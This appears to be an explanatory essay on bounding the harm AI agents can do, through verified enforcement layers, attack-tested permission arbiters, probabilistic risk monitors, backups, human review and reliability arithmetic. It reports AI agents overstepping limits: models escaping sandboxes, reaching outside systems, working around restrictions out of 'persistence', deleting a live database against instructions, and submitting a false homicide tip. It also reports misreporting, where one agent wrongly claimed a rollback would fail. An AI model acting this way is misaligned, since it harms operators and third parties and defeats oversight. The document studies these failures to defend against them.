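Moon and Varshney's containment verification uses a mathematical proof instead of inspecting the enforcement layer's code. They describe the layer as a system that is in state s, receives an action a from the AI, produces an event e that may affect the outside world, and moves to a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which of these steps are acceptable.

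For the shop, s would be the total paid so far today, a the refund the agent proposes, and e the payment the program actually makes. The policy would require e to be at most $200 and s′ to be at most $60,000. A rejected proposal still counts as a step, but its event has no effect. The agent can therefore propose a refund of $100,000 without breaking the policy, because the policy restricts only what the program lets through.

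The proof for PocketFlow, the agent framework that Moon and Varshney verified, has four steps:

1. They define the action type, which has four kinds of action. They represent the AI as a procedure that may return any action of this type at any time.
2. They write the policy. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps.
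3. They write a simplified model of the layer and prove that each of its steps obeys the policy, whichever action the AI chooses. By induction, the simplified model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
4. They write a more detailed model and prove that it refines the simplified one. The two start in matching states, and for every step the detailed model can take, the simplified model can take a matching step in response to the same action. If the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

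For any sequence of actions, including one chosen by a hostile AI, the simplified model can match every step the detailed model takes. Every step of the simplified model obeys the policy, so every step of the detailed model does too. The argument does not depend on the AI's capabilities or goals.

The theorem covers only events in the model. To apply it to a real agent, Moon and Varshney must also assume effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. If the refund agent could find the password to the shop's online banking and log in directly, the theorem would still be true but would not protect the money.

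The trusted base consists of:

- the written policy
- the definitions that match states and events in the two models
- the assumption that all effects pass through the layer
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into a typed action and hands it to the layer
- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler, which translates the verified code into Python

The AI model, its training and its instructions are not on the list. Moon and Varshney also exclude bugs in Python, the operating system and the hardware from the theorem, and recommend running the agent in a sandbox to limit the damage these could do. Their models also leave out concurrency, so the proof would not rule out two copies of the refund agent both spending the same remaining budget.

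Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert work, so Moon and Varshney had AI write the policies, models and proofs. Dafny then checked each path through the code in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. However, an AI-written specification can fail to restrict anything the agent does. One of their two test agents accessed data in a way that the standard template had no field for. When the AI could see the agent's code while writing the specification, it left the closest field blank. The safety rule then held trivially, because it restricted something that never occurred in the model, and the specification passed all the automatic checks. Someone still has to read the policy and confirm that it restricts what the agent actually does.

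### What limits cost in usefulness

Fixed rules work well when developers can list in advance everything an agent needs to do. This is much harder for programming agents, which Joos and Pradel studied. They combined 85 real programming tasks with attacks designed, for example, to steal passwords or delete system files. Each of 85 attack goals came in four forms, such as an instruction hidden in the task description or a malicious tool, for a total of 340 attacks.

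AgentBouncer checks each system call against 60 fixed rules, which allow common operations such as running standard system programs, and against decisions stored earlier in the same run. If neither covers the call, a language model called the arbiter judges it. The arbiter receives the task, the agent's latest tool call and the agent's explanation for that tool call, and assesses whether the operation is necessary and safe. It refuses anything clearly harmful. The less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. To measure the arbiter's contribution, Joos and Pradel also ran a version without it, which denied everything the fixed rules didn't allow.

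| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when not under attack | Harmless tool calls with at least one operation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.4% | 71.5% | – |
| Fixed rules only | 0% | 8.2% | 45.7% |
| Fixed rules and arbiter | 10.6% | 72.9% | 3.4% |

The fixed rules stopped every attack, but they also blocked all the agent's attempts to change files, which left it almost unable to work. Excluding the fixes that the agent submitted but failed to save in the project's code reduces the 8.2% to zero.

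No single rule would suit every task. A developer who wants to change a setting may need the agent to add a line to the file that runs whenever a terminal opens. The same edit would be suspicious if the task were to update documentation, because attackers use that file to run their own code. The arbiter can tell these situations apart, although it sees only that the agent is trying to write to the file, not the content of the edit. Five of the 20 attacks that planted malicious code in that file succeeded.

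Most of the other successful attacks took actions that were not clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The 10.6% rate is also specific to these 340 attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that attackers who adapted to the arbiter would succeed more often.

The arbiter adds little time or expense because it makes few decisions. In a typical task without an attack, which involved about 28,000 system calls, the fixed rules settled nearly 97% of the calls, the arbiter decided eight, and stored copies of its earlier decisions settled the rest. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent per task. Its standard rules allow operations but never prohibit them, because Joos and Pradel did not want to tailor prohibitions to the attacks in their test. A company could add its own prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting a particular database, which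 would structurally limit that one kind of harm.

Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks that follow a known pattern. The refund agent is a good candidate because it needs only a few kinds of action, so the shop would lose little by blocking all others.

OpenParallax shows a similar trade-off. Fokou sent 280 harmful actions straight to the engine, as if an attacker had taken over the model completely, along with 50 legitimate ones. The default settings blocked 277 of the harmful actions and none of the legitimate ones. The strictest settings blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules after early tests exposed gaps, so these results probably overstate how well the engine would handle new attacks.

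Fokou counts 74% of the blocked attacks as stopped by "deterministic" mechanisms, but fixed access rules stopped only 15%. A stage that combines pattern matching with a trained classifier stopped the other 58%. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, but like the frozen refund agent, it can still be wrong about an input nobody tested, so its protection is probabilistic.

### Estimating the chance of harm for each action

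Some monitors calculate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. They fall between a structural limit and a model's yes-or-no judgement. In some designs, a proof guarantees that the calculated probability does not understate the risk, but only if the proof's assumptions hold.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, use recorded runs of an agent to estimate the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. They sort situations into a small number of states, such as "stove on, agent outside the kitchen", and count how often the agent moved from each state to each other one. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor calculates the probability from this chain and intervenes when it falls too low.

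In tests with simulated household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks. The estimates come from recorded runs, so they can become wrong when the agent or its surroundings change.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the risk instead. In their example, an agent removes confidential data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. A classifier gives a 90% chance that A contains confidential data and a 20% chance that B does. The tool that removes the data fails 10% of the time. The combined file is unsafe if B contained confidential data, or if A did and the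 tool failed.

If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But they may be related. In the worst case, the tool fails only on files that are confidential, so the first route to a leak has a probability of 10%. The two routes might also never occur together, in which case their probabilities simply add up:

0.1 + 0.2 = 30%

A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second. The gap can be much larger. If a removal tool has a 10% failure rate and misses the same details each time, running it twice leaves the rate at 10%, but a calculation that treats the runs as independent gives 1%.

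The work needed to find the exact worst case grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a faster method that gives an approximate bound, and they prove that this bound is never lower than the true worst case. The bound can be higher, so the monitor may block some harmless actions.

The bound also depends on the probabilities used to calculate it. Engineers can estimate a tool's failure rate by testing it and applying the Clopper–Pearson formula, but this relies on all the assumptions of acceptance testing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't make the tools fail more often, though someone who can choose the wording of a file might well be able to. The threshold applies to each action separately, so if the monitor allows any action with a risk of up to 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could cause an average of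 ten violations a day.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider what to do when nobody knows the right model of the world. They start with a list of theories, each of which predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and update the probability of each theory as data comes in. Averaging the predictions can hide a serious danger that only a minority of theories recognise. They therefore look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious, meaning the one with the largest value of

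P(theory, given the data) × P(harm from this action, given the theory)

Suppose the shop gives 90% probability to the theory that a new type of refund request is ordinary, and 10% to the theory that it comes from an organised gang. The chance of fraud is 1% under the first theory and 40% under the second. The average risk is 4.9%, so a monitor that compares the average with a 5% threshold would pay the refund. The cautious monitor multiplies each theory's probability by its chance of fraud, which gives 0.009 for the first theory and 0.04 for the second. Because the gang theory has the larger product, the monitor uses its 40% estimate and blocks the refund.

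Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough independent observations, the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. They do not establish how many observations are enough, and their proof requires the true theory to be on the list. For data that is not independent, they prove a different bound. The monitor keeps every theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones, then uses the highest estimate of harm among them. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the bound holds at all times. For example, if the true theory started at 20%, α would have to be below 1% for 95% confidence.

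One experiment tested the monitor on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. With the monitor's parameter α close to zero, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to one, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a monitor that averaged the theories.

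An agent in the real world would need far more theories than anyone could list and check one by one. Bengio and colleagues expect that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, but their proofs do not cover errors in its estimates. They leave open how to correct for those errors and how to keep the agent from learning to exploit them.

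## What limits on consequences cannot guarantee

The proof that the shop can't lose more than $60,000 in a day is short and sound, but it is a proof about the payment program. It protects the shop's money only if the program runs as written, every payment goes through it, and the program counts the kind of harm that occurs. During 2025 and 2026, AI agents caused damage in several cases where someone had relied on a similar condition that turned out to be false.

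### Errors in the enforcement layer

A safeguard can itself fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a building in which engineers can't remove every source of fire, so they install a fire suppression system. They then have to consider what happens if that system fails. The shop's payment program could also fail, so the shop has to show that the program is correct, even though it no longer has to show that the agent is.

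Even a very short program can be wrong. Suppose the shop's program adds a refund to the day's total only after the bank confirms the payment. If the bank pays but a slow connection keeps its confirmation from arriving, the program records nothing, the agent tries again, and the customer gets the money twice. If this happens often enough, payments can pass $60,000 while the recorded total stays well below it. The proof holds only if the program counts every payment it makes, and this version doesn't. A programmer could fix it by reserving the money in the total before contacting the bank.

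How reliable the program has to be depends on what it holds back. With only the account's limit of $100,000 per payment, the shop's worst possible day was a loss of $100 million. Let q be the probability that the program fails on a given day. Even if an attacker controls the agent every day, the expected daily loss is at most

(1 − q) × $60,000 + q × $100,000,000

If q is one in a million, this comes to about $60,100, and the chance that the program fails adds very little to it. If q is one in 1,000, it comes to about $160,000, most of it from days when the program fails. The two parts are equal when q is about 0.0006, or one day in 1,700.

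The usual reply to this worry is that engineers can review a program this small or prove it correct. A cheaper option is to reduce the $100 million. Each morning, the shop could move $60,000 into a separate account with no overdraft and let the agent pay only from there. If the payment program failed, the bank would still refuse to pay out more than the balance. The shop's program and the bank's have little in common, so the same fault is unlikely to break both on the same day.

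Keeping the agent away from the payment program is harder than writing the program. Bloomfield and Rushby call the mechanisms that keep the parts of a real system separate "among the most difficult engineering challenges in computer science", and advise developers to use only well-tested products. Linux is among the best-tested such products, yet the Copy Fail flaw remained in its core for nearly a decade. An agent on the same computer as the payment program could have used such a flaw to change the day's total. Running the two on separate machines would help, because the flaw would then give the agent control of only its own machine.

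Agents can also look for faults, including ones that ordinary use would almost never trigger. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour getting past its sandbox's restrictions to finish a task, where earlier models had given up. The model isn't a term in the formula for a risk bound, but this case suggests that confidence in the enforcement layer should depend on how capable and persistent the model is. After a model update, the shop may need to re-examine the barriers around the agent even if nobody has changed them.

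### Effects that bypass the layer

A limit on consequences restricts only the actions that pass through it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, and the models were connected to the open internet.

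Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30. The search had missed some transcripts, including one of a January incident that the company discovered in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A mathematical proof about the sandbox software would not have prevented these incidents, because such a proof assumes that no other route to the outside exists.

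In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, reached restricted data, got around limits on one of its own tools and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

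Anthropic's responses differ in what they can guarantee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That is a structural limit, provided the connection really is off this time. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but this sets no limit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might have caught the misconfigured tests, but like any classifier it can miss things.

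In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades did not stop an agent in training from reaching the internet again on September 20.

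Monitoring worked on that occasion, but stopping the agent took much longer than it should have. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically at that point, but it continued for roughly another two and a half hours, until staff shut it down manually.

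OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers. In November it set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier models now train with no internet connection, behind three nested barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary around the whole group of computers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

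OpenAI also built a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function. That is an improvement on September's failed stop. However, the 35 seconds begin with the decision, and the agent may have been active for some time by then.

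The refund agent can show how much this matters. Suppose it has no daily limit and makes ten wrongful payments of $200 every second.

| What happens | Time until payments stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone orders a halt immediately | 35 seconds | $70,000 |
| An alert comes after 12 minutes and someone orders a halt at once | 12 minutes 35 seconds | $1.5 million |
| An alert comes after 12 minutes and staff stop the agent by hand 2.5 hours later | 2 hours 42 minutes | $19.4 million |

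Almost all of the loss in the last two rows occurs while people are noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The shop's daily limit would stop the same agent automatically after 30 seconds. Developers can rarely set such a limit for an agent that has escaped onto the internet, because nobody keeps a running total of the things it might do there, so the next best option is to halt it quickly.

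### Damage that rollback can't undo

A backup limits the damage from a deletion only if it survives the deletion. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it restored the data. Replit had kept the backups where the deletion did not affect them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

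In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database with one command to its hosting provider, Railway. Railway stored the database's backups in the same storage volume, so the command deleted them too. Crane's most recent copy elsewhere was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on that.

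Lemkin told the model not to change anything, but nothing enforced that instruction. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's permissions allowed it to delete them along with the original data. If the refund agent could delete its order database, an hourly backup that it couldn't reach would limit the loss to an hour of records, about 40 requests at the average rate. If the backup were three months old, the shop would lose the records of about 90,000 requests.

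The shop also has to keep old copies for long enough. Suppose the agent slowly corrupts the records instead of deleting them, and nobody notices for 40 days. If the shop keeps copies for 30 days, every copy it still has contains errors. The shop therefore has to discover a failure before it discards the last clean copy, and it can't enforce a limit on how long discovery takes.

Rollback and compensation can't undo some harms, such as a leak of customer records or a death. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend resilience, meaning recovery and adaptation after a failure, for new technologies where some failures are acceptable, but they say it does not apply directly where the harm would be irreversible or existential. For such systems, they suggest using the methods of resilience to detect early warnings and near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system reaches a critical stage.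 The 2026 incidents partly served as such warnings. OpenAI called its July break-in a "warning shot" and changed how it trains models in response. Relying on early warnings depends on near misses happening before a disaster and on someone noticing them.

### Harm within the limits

A limit must be high enough to allow the agent's legitimate work. The shop owes honest customers about $40,000 on an ordinary day, so it can't set a lower daily limit without refusing some of them. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore always misdirect at least $40,000 a day, and can misdirect the full $60,000 under the present limit. The honest customers might also get nothing, which the payment program would not count as a loss. An agent that declined every request would appear to cost the shop nothing.

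More specific rules can make misdirecting money much less attractive. The program could pay only to the card that bought the item, never more than the purchase price, and only once per order. Someone who wanted $60,000 in undeserved refunds would then need at least $60,000 in recent purchases across at least 300 orders, because of the $200 limit. These rules would make it impossible to empty the budget into a stranger's account, but the shop could still lose money because they can't detect a customer who lies about a broken lamp and keeps it.

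Each limit also creates its own failures. If a recall brings $90,000 of valid refunds in one day, the program will block a third of the money. The shop can let someone raise the limit for such days, but that person then becomes part of the trusted base, and a fraudster may try to trick them into raising it on an ordinary day.

Rules also leave out harms that nobody foresaw. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip saying it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

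The practical damage was small. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. But Anthropic didn't tell the police about it until October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable. A more convincing false tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

The prohibitions in this test were instructions, so they were not a risk bound. Even enforcing all of them in code would not have stopped the tip, because sending it broke none of them. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of prohibited ones because it blocks anything the designers forgot. Such a list is short for the refund agent, but nobody could write one for a test of ordinary tasks on arbitrary websites without defeating most of the test's purpose.

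In HAZOP, a method for finding harms that engineers might otherwise overlook, analysts take each output of a system and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI systems analysts may also have to ask whether the output "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". Someone who asked the first of these questions about a web form might well have thought of false reports to the police. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against considering only the machine and its immediate users. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied a broader method to a system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. Such methods make it less likely that a harm is missed, but Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that even the best are imperfect.

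Some harms are easy to foresee but hard to measure. A customer might ask the refund agent whether a lamp with a damaged cable is safe to use until the replacement arrives. If the agent says yes, no transaction passes through the payment program. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but no limit on payments would have prevented it, because the debt arose from the chatbot's answer to a question.

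The shop could restrict the agent to approved replies, which would work for questions about return windows. But the agent could then not handle unusual questions, and handling those is a large part of why a shop would use a language model. If the agent writes free text instead, the possible harm depends on what readers do with it, which the enforcement layer cannot control.

### Approval that becomes routine

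A person might recognise a harmful action that code can't. But if an employee must approve every refund above $100, they will catch the bad ones only if they are still reading carefully at the 200th request of the day.

Anthropic has reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accept about 93% of its requests for permission, and that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. These figures are compatible with careful oversight. Most of the requests may have been harmless, and the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, which suggests that they had replaced approving every step with watching for trouble. But a person who has approved 93 of the last 100 requests has good reason to expect that the next one is fine too, and may check it less carefully as a result.

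Experiments on visual search give more direct evidence that people miss rare problems. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

If the shop's reviewers behaved the same way, improving the agent would partly undermine the review. Take 1,000 refunds that wait for approval:

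| Share of refunds that are wrong | Wrong refunds | Share that reviewers miss | Wrong refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The agent has become 50 times more accurate, but the combined system is only about 12 times better. Reading refund claims differs from searching images, so the real figures could be quite different. Anyone who multiplies an agent's failure rate by a reviewer's miss rate should still measure the miss rate when bad requests are as rare as they will be in use. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays their staff examine. The shop could plant false claims among the real ones and count how many its reviewers approve.

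Even attentive reviewers can miss harm in long tasks, because requests that each look harmless can together leak customers' addresses. OpenAI argues that when models work for hours or days, approving or blocking single actions is no longer enough to track the purpose of the whole run.

Developers can at least reduce the number of approval requests, which gives users more reason to read each one. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its programming agent, Codex, to turn on Auto-Review, a feature that judges potentially dangerous operations and refers them back to the user. But the user never sees a harmful action that such a filter fails to refer, so the protection depends on both the filter's miss rate and the user's.

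### Uses that leave no safe limit

Sometimes a system's purpose is to take an action that could do serious harm. OpenAI can keep a model offline during training, but its employees can't use the model for their ordinary work unless it has access to that work. Once they start using it, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. The company then relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring, all of which have failure rates.

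Self-driving cars are a harder case, because a car that can take someone to work can also kill a pedestrian. Engineers could limit its speed to 3 miles an hour. It would then stop within about 13 centimetres of braking and would rarely hurt anyone badly, but it would be no faster than walking, so people would have little reason to use it.

At useful speeds, a separate program has to check that the car can stop in time. Let v be the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the rate at which they slow the car. The program applies the brakes whenever the distance d to the nearest obstacle satisfies

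d ≤ v × t + v² / (2b)

With a delay of half a second and good brakes on a dry road, the stopping distance is about 20 metres at 30 miles an hour and 86 metres at 70. Ordinary code can do this calculation, and engineers can prove that a car which obeys the rule will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. However, the program needs d, the distance to the obstacle, as an input. If d comes from a neural network that hasn't recognised a pedestrian in the road, the program's calculation will be correct for the input it received, but the car won't brake for the pedestrian.

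The shop's payment program doesn't have this difficulty, because the refund amount is a number in the request. A car's guard has to perceive the road, which is hard to do without machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby divide the problem in two. Given a model of what is around the car, established engineering calculations like the one above can enforce safe behaviour. The second part of the problem is to rely as little as possible on the learned components that produce that model.

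They examine several ways to do this. One is diversity: the guard uses different sensors or differently built networks from the ones it checks, so the two are less likely to miss the same pedestrian. Another is to assess perception separately for narrow sets of operating conditions, which they call micro-ODDs, instead of for driving in general. They would also arrange guards in layers. The first guard might use machine learning to perceive the road, with simpler or different systems checking it and conventionally engineered ones in the bottom layer.

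A conventional guard beneath the network might brake for any solid object that a laser or radar detects ahead, whatever it is. It would stop for some pedestrians the network missed. But it can also brake for harmless objects, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. Having two different systems also helps little in conditions where both fail, such as fog.

A car also does not always have a safe state to fall back on. A faulty train can usually halt, but a car that halts in a fast lane is in danger. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under a Cruise self-driving taxi. The taxi braked to a stop. It then tried to pull over, which its designers had intended as the safe response to a collision, but it dragged the victim for several yards and made the injuries worse.

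A car company can still limit some losses. It can restrict where its cars drive, how fast they go and how many are on the road, and it can withdraw the whole fleet after an accident. None of these limits makes a single fatal collision less severe, so the company has to show that such collisions are very rare. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US road death rate at a little over ten per billion miles. They think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that would mean one death in roughly 300 million to three billion hours of driving, which is close to aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Aviation reaches that target by relying on an understanding of how its software works, and nobody yet has such an understanding of the neural networks a car uses to recognize what is in front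 of it.

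## How much testing is needed once consequences are limited

A car company can't cap the harm from a collision, so its safety argument depends almost entirely on evidence that collisions are rare. The owner of the refund agent can cap most losses, and the caps determine how much testing the agent still needs.

### From a tolerable loss to a number of tests

Suppose the owner decides that the shop can afford to lose $100,000 a year to the agent's mistakes. The agent pays from a separate account that the shop tops up to $60,000 each morning, and the payment program blocks any refund above $200. The owner can work out the number of tests in four steps:

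1. Set aside the cost of an attack. A fraudster who controls the agent can take at most $60,000 if staff stop the agent the same day. That leaves $40,000 for ordinary mistakes.
2. Divide by the number of requests. At 365,000 requests a year, the shop can afford to lose about 11 cents per request.
3. Divide by the most that one mistake can cost. At $200 per mistake, the agent may fail on at most one request in 1,825.
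4. Apply the rule that n clean tests support a bound of 3/n at 95% confidence. The owner needs about 5,500 tests without a failure.

In general, let T be the tolerable loss, A the amount set aside for attacks, n the number of demands and c the most that one failure can cost. Testing then has to show that

p ≤ (T − A) / (n × c)

which takes about 3nc/(T − A) clean tests. The number of tests is proportional to c. Without the $200 limit, one mistake could empty the account, and the owner would need about 1.6 million clean tests.

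The owner has run 3,000 tests so far. They could run another 2,500, or lower the refund limit to $100, which would cut the requirement to about 2,700 tests. Staff would then have to handle every refund between $100 and $200.

A tight enough cap makes testing unnecessary for this purpose. If the agent could pay out only $100 a day in total, the shop would lose at most $36,500 a year even if every payment were wrong. Testing does not help if attacks alone use up the budget. Two successful attacks a year could cost $120,000, and passing every test does not show how many fraudsters will try. The owner would have to make each attack less profitable, for instance by paying refunds only to the card that bought the item.

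### Why multiplying failure probabilities is unsafe

These figures assume that the payment program works. It might not, so the owner also needs to know the probability that the agent and the program fail together. As with two copies of the agent, multiplying their separate failure probabilities gives this probability only if the failures are independent.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on conventional software. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and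 compared the results with those of a program already tested several million times.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program from California failed on 936 cases, including all 323 cases on which one program from Virginia failed. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. If the Virginia program had served as a guard for the California program, it would have been right on only about two thirds of the cases where the California program was wrong.

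Programmers working separately made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson studied one small task and caution that the result may not extend to others. They don't conclude that backup programs are useless. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite Hatton's later analysis of the same data, in which a majority vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as a single program. That improvement is much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

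Failures can coincide even when nobody copies anybody's mistakes, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose two models never fail on 99% of refund requests, and each fails on one in ten of the remaining 1%. Each then has a failure probability of 0.001. Even if their mistakes on the hard requests are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

which is 100 times the product of their failure probabilities. When one model fails, the request is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

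*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes comparing the actual gain from a majority vote with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. For example, if three programs are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the majority is actually right only 93% of the time, the gain is 3 points, or about 42% of what was expected.

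### A guard that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably believe that its design has none.

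Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair can't fail, whatever the complex system does.
2. If the simple system is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the complex one does.
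3. The pair therefore fails only if the complex system fails on this demand and the simple system is imperfect. A design either contains a fault or it doesn't, regardless of which demand comes next. A failure of the complex system may suggest that the demand is hard, but it doesn't make a fault in the simple system more likely.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

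With a failure probability of 0.001 and a 1% chance (p_B) that the guard is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 demands. The 1% is the chance that the guard can fail at all, not the share of demands on which it fails. A guard known to fail on 1% of demands is certainly imperfect, so p_B would be 1 and the bound would be no better than 0.001.

For the refund agent, one in 100,000 requests is an average over two possibilities: a 99% chance that the payment program never lets an oversized payment through, and a 1% chance that it lets through as many as one a day. It doesn't mean that one will get through every 100 days.

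The owner can now correct the earlier calculation. If engineers think there is a 1% chance that the payment program has a fault, the average cost of a mistake by the agent is at most

0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $60,000 = $798

The owner could also ask the bank to refuse any single payment above $1,000, which would reduce this figure to $208.

| What limits a single refund | Average cost of a mistake, at most | Failure rate that testing must show | Clean tests needed |
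|---|---|---|---|
| The account balance | $60,000 | 1 in 550,000 | 1.6 million |
| The balance and the payment program | $798 | 1 in 7,300 | 22,000 |
| The balance, the payment program and the bank's $1,000 limit | $208 | 1 in 1,900 | 5,700 |

A small doubt about the program quadruples the number of tests needed if a fault could expose the whole account, but barely changes it if the bank also enforces a limit. The owner will probably find it easier to arrange the bank limit than to run another 16,000 tests.

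### When the result applies

The result covers only failures the guard is meant to prevent. In the payment program, those are refunds above $200, so the result does not cover smaller undeserved refunds.

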